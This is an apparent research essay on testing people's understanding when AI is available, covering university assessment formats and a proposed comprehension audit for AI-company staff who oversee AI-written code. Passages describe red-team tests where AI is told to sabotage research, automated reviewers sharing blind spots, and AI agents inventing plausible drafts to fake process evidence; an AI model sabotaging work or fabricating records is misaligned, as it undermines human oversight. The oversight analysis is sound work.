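The argument for allowing AI is that people will have it at work. Barba and Stegner (2026), in *The Conversational Exam*, point out that professional programmers use documentation, online resources and, increasingly, AI tools. An exam without these tools may accurately measure what students can do unaided, but it is a poor measure of how ready they are for the job. Many students want practice with AI too. Fleming and Harrison-Graves (2026), in *Making AI work for students*, a blog post about research by England's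 university regulator, report that most of the students consulted thought AI literacy would be essential after university. Some employers let applicants use AI in coding interviews because they would have it on the job.

The argument for testing people without AI is strongest when their job is to catch its mistakes. Suppose an assistant answers 95 of 100 test questions correctly. An engineer who copies every answer scores 95. A colleague who copies the answers but corrects four of the five mistakes scores 99. The scores are close, although the first engineer would be useless as an overseer. If the test contained only the five questions the assistant gets wrong, the first engineer would score zero and the second would score four.

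These arguments don't really conflict. Both sides want the test to resemble the situation in which people will use their knowledge, but they have different situations in mind. Help can make the result misleading in two ways:

- If the help won't be available later, people score higher in the test than they would perform in the real situation.
- If the help will be available but people have to check it, their value depends on what they do when it is wrong. An ordinary score hardly reflects this, because the help is usually right.

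A test should therefore allow only the help that a person will have in the situation it represents and can rely on without being responsible for checking. An engineer who reviews Claude's code could bring the Python documentation to the test, but not Claude. An engineer who builds features with Claude for somebody else to review could bring both. Many engineers do both jobs, so they would need two tests.

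The rule is harder to apply when an overseer will have a second AI model to check the first. The company should allow the second model in the test only if the company has evidence that it catches the first model's mistakes. Otherwise the score may reflect two models making the same error.

### The two-lane approach

The University of Sydney has turned the idea of separate tests into policy. Its *two-lane approach* puts every assessment into one of two categories, which the University of Sydney's *Frequently asked questions about the two-lane approach to assessment* sets out roughly as follows:

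| | Lane 1: secure | Lane 2: open |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To check what each student has learned | To help students learn |
| Conditions | Supervised, in person | Unsupervised |
| Use of AI | The examiner decides whether to allow it | Students may use it, with guidance where relevant |
| Where it mainly applies | The whole degree programme | Individual course units |

The lanes differ in whether staff control the conditions, though people sometimes describe them as "without AI" and "with AI". An examiner can allow AI in a secure assessment, for example by having students criticise a chatbot's answer in a supervised room. The University of Sydney does not let teachers ban AI or restrict how students use it in open assessments, because nobody could enforce the restriction.

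*Why banning the banning of AI in assessment*, an essay in favour of prohibiting such bans, distinguishes "discursive" changes, such as telling students they may use AI only for certain things, from structural changes to the assessment itself. A discursive rule can make marks less fair, because students who obey it compete with students who don't.

Separating open coursework from supervised exams doesn't help if the university averages the marks. Suppose coursework counts for 70% of the final mark and a supervised exam for 30%. A student who gets 90 for coursework that AI largely wrote and 20 in the exam ends up with 69, a comfortable pass in most places. The university can prevent this by requiring students to pass the exam separately.

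*The off-ramp*, an essay about inclusive education, argues that the open lane will stop mattering because only secure assessments will count when a university has to defend its degrees, and that this will undo progress on inclusion. The first point is largely right, since unsupervised coursework is not good evidence of unaided understanding, however it is labelled. Whether inclusion suffers depends more on which secure assessments a university offers. Sydney recognises 13 types, so a secure assessment doesn't have to be a three-hour handwritten exam.

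A university also has to decide how many of its assessments to secure. TEQSA's *Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence* (2025), guidance from Australia's higher education regulator, sets out three pathways: checking learning across the whole degree, checking it in every unit, or combining the two. Checking across the degree needs fewer secure assessments, so it costs less and leaves more time for open work, but a student could graduate without anyone having verified what they learned in a particular unit. An AI company checking its overseers has less choice. It has to test an engineer on this month's training-data filter, because a good general record doesn't show that they understand it.

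### The dispute over England's advice

England's higher education regulator, the Office for Students, worked with Advance HE, an organisation that supports university teaching, from June to September 2026 and consulted more than 300 students and staff. Its advice, *Making AI work for students*, published on 11 November 2026, concludes that students can often use AI to complete unsupervised assessments to a high standard without having the knowledge being tested. It recommends "accessible and robust" assessment and adds that secure approaches designed to keep AI out "will often be the most effective". It also supports assessments that use AI in realistic ways, provided that teachers design them carefully enough to keep the results valid.

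Newspapers focused on the secure part. Times Higher Education's *OfS pushes in-person exams to ‘protect sector’s reputation’* (2026) reported that the regulator, the Office for Students (OfS), was urging universities to consider returning to in-person and closed-book exams. The Guardian went further and said the OfS wanted institutions to "return to traditional exams and in-person presentations".

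Rust (2026), in *Don’t throw the formative baby out with the AI-tainted bathwater*, objects to this reading, pointing out that the word "traditional" appears only once in the report, in a passing reference to the University of Melbourne's list of secure assessments. Rust fears that lecturers tired of marking coursework will take the headlines as permission to abandon decades of improvements in assessment. Rust is right about the wording, and the accompanying guidance mentions presentations, oral exams and performance-based assessments. But the OfS clearly expressed a preference for keeping AI out when a university needs to know what a student can do.

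Kelly Coate, provost of Richmond American University London, has been the most forceful critic. In Times Higher Education's *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’* (2026), Coate calls going back to analogue methods a poor test of students' skills. This is a good objection to replacing all coursework with handwritten exams, which the OfS did not propose, but a weaker one to using some supervised assessments to check that students have the knowledge they will need to judge AI's work.

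McVitty (2026), in *OfS and Advance HE assess the state of the sector for AI*, finds the conclusions hard to dispute but fairly obvious. McVitty, who edits the higher education website Wonkhe, thinks universities already know they have to protect their standards but need help doing so, since most have no roadmap, little money to invest and staff who disagree about AI.

Others wanted the regulator to be tougher. The Policy Exchange report published that August had argued that unsupervised online exams already fail regulatory requirements, according to MLex's *UK universities need stronger exam regulation to keep pace with AI* (2026). Vince Cable, a former leader of the Liberal Democrats, endorsed the report and said that in-person exams should replace remote ones unless the remote exams are fully secure, Times Higher Education reported. Villena's *Verifiable judgment* argues that universities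 should have to set a minimum share of work that students demonstrably can't delegate, and that the OfS should audit their AI assessment policies as a condition of registration.

For now, the Office for Students' *Artificial intelligence in higher education* (2026) presents its advice on test formats only as "effective practice". The regulator wrote it because universities had asked how the existing conditions of registration apply to AI. EconoTimes' *England Regulator Urges Universities to Make AI-Era Grades Reliable* (2026) reports that institutions could face sanctions if they fail to meet the regulator's requirements. A university could presumably ignore the suggested formats without penalty if it can show that its marks are reliable.

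The OfS gathered its evidence from roundtables, interviews, a survey and existing research. These methods can show what universities are doing and what worries them, but not which format measures understanding best, because nobody gave the same students two kinds of test and compared the results.

### What 55 policies recommend

University policies have the same limitation. Ansari's review of 55 policy documents shows what institutions recommend, and it suggests that few favour a single format. Thirty-one documents promoted more than one kind of assessment, and another seven promoted hybrids, such as an open project followed by an oral defence. Only two promoted just secure assessment, and one just open assessment. Twenty-one mentioned checking students' work through oral questions or evidence of how they did it. Ansari classed 17 documents as mainly asking students to declare their AI use,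 and only two as still relying mainly on detection and punishment.

These counts describe the sample, not universities in general, and nine of the documents come from King's College London. An AI model proposed the codes and only Ansari checked them, so a second person might have classified some documents differently. The documents also record official policy, which lecturers may not follow.

Ansari's distinction between *friction* and *assurance* is useful for judging test formats. Friction makes AI answers worse or harder to produce. A teacher might add friction by asking about last week's class or requiring students to use their own data. Assurance comes from watching the person do the work or asking them unpredictable questions about it. Friction wears off as models improve, as it did with the take-home test that Hume kept redesigning at Anthropic. Assurance lasts longer, though people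 will probably find ways around it too.

### Supervised written exams

A supervised written exam shows what people can recall and work out on their own in a few hours. It has an advantage in *reliability*, the degree to which the same person would get a similar result with different questions or a different examiner. An unreliable test can't validly measure one person's understanding, because too much of the score comes from luck.

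Written exams can be reliable partly because they have room for many questions. A standard formula, the Spearman–Brown formula, estimates how much this helps. If the result from one question has reliability *r*, then the total from *k* similar questions has reliability

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

on a scale from 0 (all luck) to 1 (no luck). Suppose that one question has a reliability of 0.3. Two questions then give 0.46 and ten give 0.81. Everyone can also answer the same questions, and markers can grade the scripts without seeing the names.

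A valid exam has to include new examples and unexplained faults as well as be reliable. Otherwise, it can reliably measure whether staff have memorised a summary rather than their understanding.

Unaided written tests have better evidence behind them than most other formats. Shen and Tamkin used a quiz to find a gap in learning that didn't show in the finished programs, but they didn't follow participants to see who would later catch a serious fault at work.

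People can cheat in a supervised exam by using a hidden device or sending someone else to sit it. Ansari cites older research on students who pay others to do their work, which found that even supervised exams are not a complete safeguard. Exams also exclude skills that take longer than an afternoon to demonstrate. Paul Vincent Smith, commenting on Villena's article, defends well-designed exams as real demonstrations of ability but wants to leave room for slow learning, reflection and writing. Running an exam requires rooms, supervisors and travel, but adding one more person costs relatively little.

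### Oral examinations

In an *oral examination*, an examiner asks questions live and follows up on the answers. The follow-up questions are its main advantage over a written exam, because they take people beyond rehearsed answers. Alex Standen of the London School of Economics says oral exams can reveal students making connections across a course and thinking on their feet (Wright and Ji, 2026, *AI has universities talking about oral assessment*).

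The usual objection to examining people one at a time is that it takes too long. Barba and Stegner tried to solve this problem in a 58-student engineering computation course at George Washington University. One of the two had welcomed AI into the course in 2024, with results they call disastrous. Students pasted the homework into a chatbot, submitted its code to an automatic grader and kept trying until they got high marks. Attendance and learning both slumped.

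The teachers replaced this with a *conversational exam*. Students came in groups of five or six for half an hour, sat around a table with their laptops and shared their screens. The exam then went as follows:

1. Each student drew a question from a paper bag, read it aloud, and had about two minutes to write the code while explaining it. One question asked for ten equally spaced numbers from zero to pi, stored as an array, and the array's magnitude.
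2. Depending on how the student did, the examiner gave a hint, switched to a simpler version or asked a harder follow-up, such as how the answer would change if a matrix were not symmetric. The teachers had written all of these in advance.
3. After everyone had answered, each student drew a harder question from a second bag and had about three minutes for it.

Each bag held 30 questions. The lead teacher asked them, a second teacher marked the answers and watched the screens, and an assistant kept time. Students could use notes and the internet. They could also ask an AI system to explain an error message or clarify the documentation, but not to write code or tell them how to solve a problem they hadn't yet attempted. This is a good example of allowing help selectively, and the teachers could enforce the limits because the second teacher could see if someone opened a chatbot.

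For each question, the student received ratings from 1 to 4 for technical skill (*T*), conceptual understanding (*C*), and problem-solving and communication (*P*). The score was

10*T* + 10*C* + 5*P*

and the final mark was the average over the two questions. The lowest possible mark is therefore 25, so the class average of around 80 is less impressive than it would be on a scale starting at zero. It corresponds to an average rating of 3.2 out of 4.

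The ten sessions took five hours over two days. Three staff attended, so the exams used 15 staff-hours, or about 16 minutes per student, not counting the considerable work of preparing 60 questions and their marking sheets. A single examiner seeing each student alone for 15 minutes would have needed about as many staff-hours. The group format mainly shortened the exam period, and it did so by questioning each student for only about five minutes.

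Barba and Stegner conclude that the format works. They found it clear who had engaged with the course, and they could post grades within hours. But they argue that the format is valid because of its design, and did not compare it with another test. Their claim that nobody can fake live coding through memorisation is a little too strong for questions that a prepared student can answer in a minute. With 58 draws from each bag of 30, each question came up about twice on average, so students in later groups could also have heard some questions from earlier ones. The follow-ups reduce this problem but do not remove it.

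A few students who answered badly complained that random questions were unfair. Barba and Stegner suspect the students were blaming an unfamiliar format, but the complaint has some merit, because a mark based on two questions depends heavily on which two a person gets. A company could reduce the luck by asking each engineer more questions, though the exam would take longer.

Bias is harder to control in an oral exam than in a written one because the examiner hears the student's accent and can notice nervousness. Wright and Ji worry that examiners will reward confidence that some students have built through years of speaking up. Marion Heron of the University of Surrey told them that departments introducing oral exams and presentations were "assessing it, but they're not teaching it". Ansari adds that oral exams can disadvantage non-native speakers and students who need adjustments for a disability.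 These concerns are reasonable, but neither source measures the size of the effect.

Examiners can leave polished delivery out of the marking criteria. Yang Yang of the London School of Economics told Wright and Ji that the aim is to assess how students think, which is separate from how well they communicate. But a person who struggles to speak may still be unable to show what they know. The conversational exam gave a fifth of its marks for problem-solving and communication, including clarity of explanation. Prepared questions and marking sheets probably help, as structure does in job interviews.

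**Anxiety** could also distort the result. Barba and Stegner believe that examining people in groups made them less nervous, and they had everyone type a simple command together as a warm-up. But they didn't measure anxiety, and some people would find it worse to fail in front of five colleagues than one examiner. Practice should help, and Hannah Lavery of the Open University told Wright and Ji that a single high-stakes oral exam without preparation "does our students a disservice".

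An oral exam also has to take place in person to exclude AI. The University of Sydney has demonstrated AI transcribing and assisting in online oral exams. A candidate on a video call could read out answers as they appear on the screen, and none of the interviewers in the ChatGPT interview experiment noticed candidates doing this.

**AI-run oral exams** could make long individual exams affordable, with enough questions to reduce the role of luck. Fabric's job interviews show that AI can question thousands of people, but not that it judges them accurately. A candidate at home could also have another AI system answer the questions. The AI that staff oversee would be a poor choice to examine them, just as it is a poor choice to write their answer key. Until someone compares AI examiners' marks with those of independent experts, using AI examiners for practice sessions is safer than relying on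 their marks.

### Criticising an AI answer

Some teachers ask students to use AI and then mark the students' evaluations of its answers. This format is appealing for testing people who oversee AI systems, because much of their job is finding weaknesses in the systems' work.

Islam and Roelleke (2026), in *Assessment Design in the GenAI Era*, describe a version used in a database course with about 270 students at a British university. For each question, students gave three responses:

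- **X1** was an answer from the web or an AI tool, with evidence of where it came from.
- **X2** was the student's own answer.
- **X3** was the student's evaluation of X1.

One student, surprised that AI was now required, asked whether they had to know if its answer was wrong. The teachers replied that this was part of the assessment. They introduced the format gradually, with practice coursework, assessed coursework and a practice exam before the final.

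The course team also tested draft questions on tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek. If a tool gave an almost complete answer to a generic prompt, they revised the question and tested it again. For example, they changed "list and explain" the types of data warehouse schema (ways of organising data for analysis) to "list and classify" them. A current model can presumably classify schemas too, so this sort of change makes AI help less convenient but doesn't prevent it. Teachers would also have to repeat the testing with every new model, and the results would cover only the prompts they tried.

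The more serious weakness is that students took the final exam online, where nothing stopped them from having AI write X2 and X3 as well. A student could ask one model for an answer, a second for a better one, and a third to explain the difference. Ansari makes the same objection to all unsupervised critique tasks and recommends following them with a short oral or supervised check. Islam and Roelleke offer the pattern as a design method and don't claim to have measured gains in learning.

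The format is much more secure if an examiner gives everyone the same AI answer in a supervised room and then removes access to the AI. This also removes the advantage of paying for a better model. Markers still have more to read than in an ordinary exam, and they have to agree on what counts as a good criticism, because a vague remark such as "lacks depth" can sound thoughtful while applying to almost any answer.

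Another option is to let people use AI freely for a piece of work and then question them about it. Ansari illustrates this with an essay on the psychologist Albert Bandura's theory of social learning. AI can easily write a 500-word summary of the theory, so the mark is very weak evidence of understanding. If the student then has to defend specific choices in the essay, the examiner can see whether they understand what they submitted. Because the assurance comes from the oral part, this format has the same problems with luck, bias and cost as other oral exams.

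### Finding planted faults

An examiner can also give people work that contains a known fault and ask them to find it. This is a more direct test of the skill an overseer needs than asking for an explanation. For example, an engineer might receive the code for a data filter in which a changed setting silently deletes documents, with no hint about where to look.

The examiner has to include work without faults, because someone who flags everything will find every fault. The examiner can correct for this by subtracting the share of sound items a person flags from the share of faulty items they flag. Suppose five of ten code samples are faulty. An engineer who flags all ten scores 1 − 1 = 0. One who flags four faulty samples and one sound sample scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The examiner should also ask what is wrong with each flagged sample, since a person may flag a faulty sample for the wrong reason.

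Dissanayake and colleagues' study provides a little evidence that this format measures something real. Its hidden faults separated experts from beginners, as a useful test should, though each group had very few people. Success also varied so much between tasks that the result of a test with a single fault would mostly reflect how easy that fault was.

A test that asks people to find faults in code is not valid if they can give the code to an AI assistant. Assistants are good at finding common faults, so examiners need to supervise the test or use faults that current assistants miss. Supervision is the more durable choice. The test also takes a lot of work to prepare, because an expert has to create believable faults and check that the other samples are sound.

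A planted-fault test may overestimate how well people oversee AI in practice, because candidates know that faults are likely and look hard for them. At work, an engineer may approve 50 good changes in a row and pay less attention to the next one. A company could test people in more normal conditions by occasionally planting a fault in real work, if it can safely remove the fault before release.

### Predicting what a system will do

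In a prediction test, people say what a system will do with inputs they haven't seen. The examiner then runs the system and scores each answer against the actual output, so nobody has to judge how convincing the person sounds.

How the examiner chooses the documents affects how much a score reveals. If the filter keeps 90% of all documents and the examiner picks 20 at random, an engineer who knows nothing about the filter can say "keep" every time and expect to get 18 right. If the examiner instead chooses ten that the filter keeps and ten that it discards, the same strategy gets only ten right. Somebody who guesses at random would get 15 or more right about 2% of the time, so a score of 15 is fairly good evidence of some knowledge, although the engineer could still have missed the filter's most important rule.

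People can also predict correctly without knowing why. An engineer who has watched the filter run for months may have noticed that it discards short documents but not know which rule does so. It helps to ask for a reason with each prediction and to include inputs on which two plausible explanations disagree. For example, if one engineer thinks the filter checks a document's length and another thinks it checks the language, they should make different predictions about a long document in an unusual language.

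This test also needs supervision, because an assistant with access to the code could work out the answers or run the program. The test is easy to mark once somebody has chosen good inputs. If a system is too slow to run for a test, the examiner could use saved results from an earlier run that the candidate hasn't seen.

The argument for prediction tests rests more on logic than on evidence. Someone who can predict a system's behaviour in new cases must know something about it, while someone who can only repeat an explanation may not. A separate study would be needed to show that people who predict well are also good at noticing dangerous behaviour.

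### Logs of the working process

Instead of setting a test, an organisation can keep records of how people did the work, such as drafts, code changes and conversations with an AI assistant. A reviewer can see from these records that an engineer approved a long change within seconds of opening it, but they are less useful for showing that someone who spent an hour on the change understood it.

Conversations with assistants give some evidence of what a person understands. In Li and colleagues' study of board-game puzzles, explaining one's thinking to the assistant accounted for about 13% of the variation in later unaided performance. That is far too little to judge whether a particular person understands something, but it might help a company choose whom to test.

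The connection would probably weaken if staff knew the company was scoring their conversations. An engineer could ask thoughtful questions to raise their score and ignore the answers. Students can also fake drafts, and Ansari notes that process evidence from unsupervised work can be reconstructed afterwards. An AI agent could write an essay and then invent three earlier drafts with plausible mistakes.

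A log is more trustworthy if someone else witnessed the work. Wright and Ji report that staff on a master's programme at the University of Manchester record about five hours of supervision conversations per student, and that students' responses to supervision count towards their assessment. This is closer to a long oral exam than to a folder of drafts, and it takes a lot of time. Automatic logs are easy to collect, but people have to read them, and detailed monitoring intrudes on staff who have done nothing wrong.

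### Declarations of AI use

The easiest option is to ask people whether they used AI. This can help teachers start a conversation and let honest students record what they did, but it is a very weak safeguard.

Ansari found that institutions value declarations of AI use, but the limited evidence suggests many students don't complete them. In a survey of 94 law students at one faculty in Brazil, 71% said they did not indicate in their work when they had used AI. With only one faculty surveyed, that percentage may not apply elsewhere. McVitty reports that students are anxious about declaring their own AI use and suspect that their peers are benefiting from it illicitly. The signed statements in the American university admissions study don't seem to have deterred many applicants.

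Even a truthful declaration of AI use is weak evidence of how well someone understands the work. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the people who only delegated the coding and the two who then asked questions about the code could all have honestly declared that AI wrote it, though the two groups' quiz scores were very different.

### Comparing the formats

The table's last column shows whether researchers have compared a format's results with another sign of learning or skill, or whether people recommend the format mainly for its design.

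| Format | What it can show | What defeats it | Reliability | Cost | Evidence of validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised written exam | Unaided recall and problem-solving | Hidden devices, rehearsed questions | Good with many questions | Moderate | Measured: unaided quizzes revealed gaps that finished work hid |
| Oral exam | Understanding under follow-up questions | Live AI help if online | Low if short; examiner bias possible | High | Recommended; conversational exam not compared with another test |
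| Criticising an AI answer | Judgement of AI's work | AI writing the critique | Depends on clear marking criteria | Moderate to high | Recommended; X1-X2-X3 study did not measure learning |
| Finding planted faults | Ability to notice errors | AI finding them | Low with few faults | High to prepare | Measured in one small study |
| Predicting behaviour | Knowledge of how a system responds | AI reading the code, or running the system | Good with many balanced inputs | Low to moderate | Recommended on logical grounds |
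| Process logs | How somebody worked | Invented drafts, questions asked for show | Unclear | Low to collect, high to read | Measured: weak link with later unaided performance |
| Declarations | What somebody says they did | Silence or a false answer | Poor | Very low | Evidence mostly unfavourable |

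## How would AI companies test their staff's understanding, and could AI help defeat the test?

As of early December 2026, no AI company seems to have announced that it tests whether its staff understand the AI-written work they are responsible for, though one could be doing so privately. The most detailed proposal for such a test, the *comprehension audit*, dates from October 2026, and nobody has tried it yet.

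### What companies measure now

In March 2026, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, proposed 14 ways to track how far AI has taken over AI research and with what effects. They define oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it, but none of their 14 measures tests what staff understand. These come closest:

- In red-teaming experiments, a company instructs an AI system to sabotage research and counts how often its safeguards catch the attempt. The safeguards may be automatic, so a good result needn't involve anyone who understands the sabotaged code.
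- Time-tracking software records how long researchers spend reviewing AI output. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that it can't record mental effort.
- In retrospectives, a company counts the defects in past AI output and compares work that people reviewed with work they didn't. This could reveal that review is failing, but only after the defects have come to light.

The companies' own figures also don't measure whether staff understand the work. Anthropic estimates that Claude "led" 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, meaning that Claude did most of a task while a person supervised, corrected and approved it. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can do all of this without understanding the work. OpenAI publishes how often people have to intervene in an agent's tasks, but an engineer may intervene after reading the code or only because the program crashed.

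Both companies have relied increasingly on automated checks. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) describes an OpenAI model that reviews every code change proposed inside the company, and reports that over 80% of developers' reactions were positive. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, wrote in July 2026 that the next step was for Claude to start most agents itself, while "you steer by intent and monitor by exception".

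Automated review has an advantage over questioning staff because it can cover every change. If it works well enough, a company might reasonably ask why people need to understand the code too. Bodkin and colleagues answer that nobody has shown AI review to be adequate by itself, and that people should stay in charge until somebody does. Their argument is strong when the code shapes the next model, where a mistake may be hard to undo, and weaker when the code is a tool that formats meeting notes. OpenAI's reviewer was also part of the same Codex model that generated code, so the two could share blind spots.

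The closest legal requirement is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which applies to AI systems the Act classes as high-risk. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their capacities and limitations, interpret their output and override them. The article doesn't specify how much understanding is enough. It also concerns people who oversee a system in use, whereas an engineer at an AI company may be responsible for code that helps build one that isn't in use yet.

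*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts two ways of checking compliance with Article 14. An inspector could use a checklist to check whether overseers had received adequate training, or could have them monitor a system for a set period and count how many of its errors they caught. The checklist is cheaper, but a training record is poor evidence of understanding for the same reasons that a workplace quiz is. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but its auditors check that management processes exist rather than testing staff.

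### A minimum level of understanding

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that companies should set a minimum level of understanding for overseers, the *Cognitive Integrity Threshold*, and check regularly that they meet it. An overseer above the threshold can do three things without AI: find errors in plausible output, reconstruct the reasoning behind the work under time pressure, and recognise when to stop and call for help. Being good at one doesn't make up for being unable to do another.

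For software engineers, they suggest unaided exercises such as diagnosing a planted bug, tracing the cause of a past failure, or explaining an *invariant*, a condition that should always hold. For example, the engineer responsible for the training-data filter might have to show how the code ensures that every deleted document appears in a log.

Lin and colleagues believe that oversight collapses abruptly once understanding falls below a threshold, because AI help hides the decline until something unusual happens. This is plausible, but they don't measure this threshold or say where a company should set the pass mark. A single mark for everyone would make little sense. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) says that whether understanding is adequate depends on the person, the thing to be understood and the purpose. A manager deciding whether to release a model needs to know different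 things from the engineer who maintains its filter.

Lin and colleagues also expect people to give formulaic answers if the checks become routine or if managers reward only speed. An AI assistant would make this easier by supplying those answers. Lin and colleagues recommend asking about the particular work, saving checks for unfamiliar or high-stakes situations, and counting the time they take as part of the job. When staff fail a check, a company should redesign the work, add a second reviewer or give responsibility to someone who can handle it.

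### How a comprehension audit works

Bodkin and colleagues turn this general principle into a procedure with consequences. Their independent auditors would work roughly as follows:

1. The auditors learn how the company works and follow its projects. They choose a *contribution*, such as a new dataset, a finished experiment or a change to how the company trains its models. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is accountable for all of it, even if AI agents wrote every line.
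2. They study the code, design documents, results and records of decisions without telling the team. They may decide at this point that a meeting isn't needed, but then have to explain why in a short report.
3. They tell the team about the audit and arrange a meeting soon enough that its members can't make up for what they don't know. The company proposes who should attend, and the auditors can require others to come.
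4. The meeting lasts up to about 90 minutes and resembles a thesis defence. The auditors ask what the work does, why the team designed it that way and how it can fail, then follow up on the answers. Staff have to say when an answer relies on something they learned after finishing the work.
5. The auditors write a report with a grade. The team can ask for corrections and appeal to a review board.

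The required depth depends on the subject:

| Required depth | Subjects | What it could mean for the data filter |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, behaviour of the code, how the team worked | Explaining what happens to a document in an unidentified language, and why |
| Familiarity | Main findings, analysis of results | Knowing how the team measured whether filtering improved the model |
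| Limited | Inner workings of AI models, root causes of their behaviour | Nobody has to explain why the trained model is bad at Faroese |

The last row addresses the objection that nobody fully understands modern AI models. Regulators can license nuclear reactor operators partly because engineers understand reactor physics well. Nobody could meet an equally demanding standard for AI models, so the row sets a lower one, which a team can pass with little idea why its model misbehaves.

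The team passes if, for each important aspect, at least one member can answer adequately. This is realistic for a large project, though it can leave a company dependent on one person. If that person leaves, Bodkin and colleagues would give the people continuing important work about two months to regain the lost understanding.

There are three grades. A **pass** may come with optional advice. A **conditional pass** gives the team a deadline to fix less critical gaps. After a **failure**, the company must pause the release of anything that depends on the work, including for internal use, until the auditors verify that the team has fixed the problem. A single critical gap is enough for a failure, and a whole unit can lose its permission to release after repeated failures. If the meeting doesn't take place in time, the same restrictions apply until it does.

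### Two invented audits

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grades with two fictional cases, which Claude drafted and they edited. In the first, a team has built a system that tries out different training settings and automatically passes the best model on to other teams. AI agents wrote about 70% of the code. The team leader describes the design well and says that the system excludes any run that stops early. When the auditor asks to see where the code does this, a colleague opens it and finds that it fills in a stopped run's missing scores with the median of the completed runs. The system could therefore select an unfinished model as the best, and nobody knows whether it has. The team fails, although people had reviewed every change and the automated tests had passed.

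The second case is more debatable. An engineer got a strange test result, reran the test on a different machine with a different random seed, and reported only the second result. Under questioning, the engineer can't justify leaving out the first. The team still passes, because the engineer knows what happened and, in Bodkin and colleagues' view, made an error of scientific judgement. One could equally say that an engineer who thinks the second test settled the matter hasn't understood the result. Auditors would probably disagree about such cases, and a release could depend on how they judge them.

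### Choosing what to audit

Auditors can't question people about everything, so they have to look for warning signs or choose at random. Bodkin and colleagues gathered their data on open-source code reviews partly to show what a warning sign might look like. Besides the fall in reviewers' comments, they found that people reviewed about half of the changes from the busiest accounts (those that merged at least 300 changes in a single quarter) in early 2024, but fewer than 30% by mid-2026. These accounts' share of all merged changes rose from 4.7% to 15.2%.

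These figures measure attention rather than understanding. Reviewers may leave fewer comments per line because AI writes longer code for the same job. The researchers also defined the busiest accounts by volume, without checking how much they used AI. In projects that were active throughout the study, the review rate fell only to about 40%. A drop in attention is a good reason to audit a team, but a team whose attention holds steady may still not understand its work, as the first fictional case shows.

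Random selection makes it possible to calculate how many audits a company needs. Suppose that a share *f* of its contributions would fail. If failures are independent, the chance that *n* randomly chosen audits all miss them is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore

*D* = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

and solving for *n* gives

*n* = ln(1 − *D*) / ln(1 − *f*)

With a failure rate of 25% and a target of 99%, the formula gives 16.01. Sixteen audits would fall just short, so the company needs 17. Rounding up in the same way produces Bodkin and colleagues' whole table:

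| Share of work that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding a failure | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Seventeen audits a quarter is a small number for a large company, but the aim is to detect a general breakdown in understanding, not to catch every case. If a company produced 1,000 contributions in a quarter and 250 of them would fail an audit, 17 random audits would find about four of those and miss the rest.

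The table also assumes that auditors always recognise a failure. A further calculation, which is not in the paper, shows what happens if AI help lets half of the failing teams pass. A true failure rate of 25% then looks like 12.5%, and the company needs

ln(0.01) / ln(0.875) = 34.5, or 35 audits

for a 99% chance of finding a failure. If it still runs only 17, its chance falls to about 90%. That is less of a loss than one might expect, because the auditors need only one team whose AI help doesn't work. The damage to individual results is worse. Without AI help, none of the teams that pass lack understanding. With it, 12.5 of every 87.5 passes, or one in seven, go to teams that should have failed.

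### Can the audit resist AI help?

Bodkin and colleagues rely on three defences against people who pass with AI help instead of their own understanding. The first is a **promise not to blame individuals**. Staff who can't answer aren't disciplined or marked down in performance reviews, so they have less reason to pretend. But a failure can still hold up a launch that the whole team has worked on for months, and colleagues will remember who couldn't answer.

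The promise may also make cheating less risky. Auditors can fail a team they suspect of getting answers from AI, but a team that expected to fail anyway loses nothing by cheating. A company could address this by setting no penalty for saying "I don't know" and a serious one for reading out an assistant's answer.

The second defence is **short notice**, which limits cramming. The proposal leaves the exact period to each company. Two days would once have been too short to learn a large unfamiliar codebase, but AI has made cramming much faster. Auditors can ask follow-up questions to detect rehearsed answers. They also ask staff to disclose what they learned shortly before the test, though this depends on staff being honest. A few hours' notice would work better than a few days', but it would disrupt people's work.

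The third defence is the **ban on AI-generated answers** during the meeting. Like any oral exam, the meeting has to be held in person to keep AI out. The ban is probably the strongest of the three defences because auditors can follow up on the answers.

The ban has an exception that could undo much of this work. Staff may use AI assistants to navigate and display the code, but not to analyse it. That distinction is clear when an engineer asks for a file by name, but much less so when they ask, "Where does the filter handle documents in unidentified languages?" The assistant has to interpret the code to find the right line, and once the line is on the screen, the engineer can read out what it does.

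In the first fictional case, the team failed because its leader answered before anyone looked at the code. If the colleague had searched first, the team could have given the correct answer and perhaps passed. Auditors could prevent this by having staff answer before they open anything, or by allowing only an ordinary text search.

**Auditors' own use of AI** is another weak point. They may use it to explore and understand the work beforehand, provided that they understand the work well enough to run the meeting and justify the grade themselves. Auditing without AI would be hard. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time, or roughly 45 hours each, and one contribution can contain hundreds of code changes. But if auditors prepare with the model that wrote the code, the audit has the same weakness as an AI-written quiz. They should at least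 use a different model and read the riskiest parts of the code themselves.

AI may also have written the **documents that auditors use as evidence**. Auditors look for design notes and decision records from the time of the work, because these are harder to produce overnight than a good answer. But a note that an agent wrote in March shows only that an explanation existed then, and the engineer may never have read it. Since missing documents count against a team, the audits could even encourage staff to have AI write more of them. The engineer's conversations with the agent would be better evidence, though still weak.

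### What a pilot could show

Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month pilot with two full-time auditors and at least 22 audits, enough for a 90% chance of finding at least one failure if 10% of the work would fail. Company staff would spend about 150 hours in total. The auditors would grade separately, and one measure of success is whether they agree at least 90% of the time.

That target may be too easy. If two auditors each passed 95% of the work at random, they would still agree about 90.5% of the time. Agreement on the failures and conditional passes would be more informative, but there might be very few of them. Bodkin and colleagues also accept that if the pilot finds few gaps, they won't be able to tell whether staff understand their work or the audit misses gaps.

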